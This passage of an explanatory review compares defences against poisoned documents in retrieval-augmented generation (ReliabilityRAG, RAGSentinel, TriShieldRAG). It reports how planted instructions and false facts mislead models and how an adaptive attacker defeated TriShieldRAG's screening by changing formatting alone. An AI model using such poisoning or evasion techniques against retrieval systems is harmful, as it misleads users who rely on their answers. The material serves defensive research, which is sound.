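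Breaking ties by rank makes sense if rank reflects trust. Shen and colleagues designed their method for web search, where search engine operators have fought ranking manipulation for two decades. But many company systems rank documents only by similarity to the question, and attackers write their texts to score well on that measure. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank for this reason. In the Arden Bridge example, Shen and colleagues' method keeps D1 and D2 and answers 1931 if D1 ranks first, but answers 1957 if D4 ranks first, regardless of which date is true.

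The researchers prove that the chosen group is very likely to contain no poison if at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and the NLI model makes few mistakes. For example, with two planted documents in ten, the model meets this condition if its error rate is below about 3% when comparing two honest answers and below about 23% when comparing an honest answer with a planted one. The theorem requires a "large enough" number of documents, so it doesn't guarantee any particular probability for ten. It also doesn't cover the example above, where 30% of the documents are poisoned.

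Their main tests used planted instructions, with one affected document in ten. The table gives the accuracy on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy on clean questions, probably because the model writes its final answer from whole documents instead of keywords. Its advantage over RobustRAG was larger for short biographies, where a Llama model scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG when nothing was poisoned. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false facts. ReliabilityRAG appears to be the contradiction filter that let through most of the successful two-document attacks in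 the InceptionRAG experiments.

Searching for the largest group takes too long with hundreds of documents, so a second version draws 20 random samples of two documents each and compares the resulting answers. Higher-ranked documents are more likely to be sampled. With 50 documents and the researchers' weights, the top one has about a 10% chance of being picked at each draw, while the last has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 samples. A planted document in 50th place therefore did no measurable harm on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, where accuracy stayed at 68.6%, but a genuine correction in that position would have no effect either.

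### Keeping the documents nearest the majority

RAGSentinel replaces the vote with a measure of distance. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, a preprint, feed the question to a separate encoder, first alone and then with each document. The change in the encoder's internal numbers is meant to capture what the document contributes to the answer. After limiting unusually large changes and subtracting the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, they find the geometric median of the results zᵢ:

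c = the point x that minimises Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖.

For points on a line, this is the ordinary median, which a minority of documents can't move far. If seven documents lie at 0 and three planted ones at 10, the mean is 3 but the median is 0. RAGSentinel scores each document by how much its direction differs from those of c and its nearest neighbours, and drops those beyond a certain radius. Like GLAD, it passes on at most half of the retrieved set, even when no document is poisoned.

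Quan and colleagues prove that the method removes all the poison under three main conditions. Fewer than half of the documents are poisoned, the clean ones lie close together, and every poisoned one lies far enough from every clean one. The proof also demands more agreement among the clean documents as the poison increases. It bounds the error in the estimated centre by

k / (k − 2k′) × the largest distance between two clean documents.

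With ten documents, the multiplier is 1.25 for one planted document and 5 for four, so with four planted, the clean documents must be a quarter as far apart to give the same bound. An operator can't check these distances without knowing which documents are clean.

The researchers compared RAGSentinel with several other defences, though not with ReliabilityRAG. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with ten documents, one of them from PoisonedRAG.

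| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy with no attack | Attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78% | 38% | 76% | 51% |
| CrAM | 75% | 29% | 76% | 38% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 55% | 23% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 9% | 71% | 19% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 61% | 6% |

RAGSentinel had the lowest attack success rates here, but it lost 7 points of accuracy on clean Natural Questions items and 15 on HotpotQA. With Mistral-7B, the losses were only 2 and 5 points. RobustRAG lost more on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two documents. CrAM kept its accuracy but stopped few attacks. Its developers assumed that good credibility scores would come from elsewhere, whereas Quan and colleagues classify it as a check on consistency between documents. Weak scores may therefore explain its result.

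With two planted documents, RAGSentinel kept attack success below 14%. With four or more, false answers outnumbered correct ones, even though four documents in ten is still a minority and the first condition of the proof still holds. Attackers who knew the procedure did slightly better than ordinary PoisonedRAG, with up to 11% success on HotpotQA, but they couldn't query the encoder. Quan and colleagues leave defending against attackers with that access as an open problem.

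The distance reflects disagreement with the majority, although they describe it as a trace left by false claims. A genuine correction found on one page out of ten could lie just as far from the others.

### TriShieldRAG and the attacker who knew the defence

An operator might hope that several imperfect defences would cover one another's mistakes. Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG to do this, and their preprint is valuable because it reports in detail how the combination failed. The system has three stages:

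- **Screening.** Each document gets a suspicion score based on its wording, and the system blocks it at 0.5 or above.
- **Trust ranking.** The remaining documents get a trust score, and the system drops those below 0.35.
- **Consensus.** Three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the same remaining documents. If at least two agree, the system gives their answer. Otherwise, it drops the least trusted third of the documents and asks once more.

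The tests used 100 questions per dataset, five planted documents per question and five retrieved documents.

| Dataset and attacker | Attack success with no defence | With TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original PoisonedRAG | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, original PoisonedRAG | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The adaptive attacker changed only the documents' formatting and kept the false passages. Screening then missed all 500 planted documents on each of the three datasets. Screening had accounted for nearly all of the defense's effect against the original attack, so the 1% gave no evidence that the later stages could stop an attack. The formatting change also weakened the attack, reducing its success against the undefended system from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions.

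The later stages failed because both judge the retrieved set as a whole. The trust score of a document is

0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance,

where consistency measures how much of the document's wording also appears in the other retrieved documents. Mohanty and colleagues expected planted documents to look more consistent than clean ones only once they made up more than half of the set. They measured the actual crossover at a share of 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO. With five documents, the ranking can therefore tolerate one planted document on the first two datasets and two on the third.

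Texts written to support the same false claim share many words, and the measure counts shared words rather than documents, so a minority of such texts can dominate. This doesn't predict where the crossover falls. Before testing MS-MARCO, the researchers used a formula based on shared wording to predict a crossover below 0.214, but they withdrew the formula after measuring 0.558. An operator therefore has to measure the crossover on their own collection.

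The trust ranking used a label that no real operator would have, which marked the planted documents as poisoned. The label gave them a source value of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary documents, and this difference lowered their trust scores by 0.18. At equal relevance, a planted document could outrank an ordinary one only if its consistency was more than 0.51 higher. Even so, when four in five documents were planted, a planted document had the highest trust score for 32% of Natural Questions items and 63% of HotpotQA items.

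Mohanty and colleagues think the second round of the consensus stage adds to the harm. They say that when the models disagree, the system drops clean documents because planted ones have higher trust scores. Their own test on Natural Questions, which fixed the number of planted documents for each question, doesn't support this explanation. When two to four of the five documents were planted, the second round removed a clean document for at most one question in 100.

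| Planted documents among five | Attack success | Average agreement among the models | Questions that lost a clean document in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 of 100 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement fell by only 0.10 as the number of planted documents rose from zero to four, while attack success rose by 79 percentage points. Agreement then returned to 0.96 when all the evidence was poisoned and nearly every answer was wrong, so a high value can't distinguish a clean set from a completely poisoned one. Mohanty and colleagues overstate the problem when they call agreement "anti-correlated" with correctness, because the two fell together up to four planted documents.

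The second round was most wasteful when no documents were poisoned. The three models sometimes phrased the same fact differently, which the system treated as disagreement, so it removed a clean document for 11 questions in 100.

Using models from three companies didn't make their errors independent, because all three read the same documents. The researchers conclude that RobustRAG's method, answering from each document separately, is sounder. It would limit the damage from one planted document in five, provided enough of the others contained the right answer. If all five were planted, the separate answers would also agree on a false answer.
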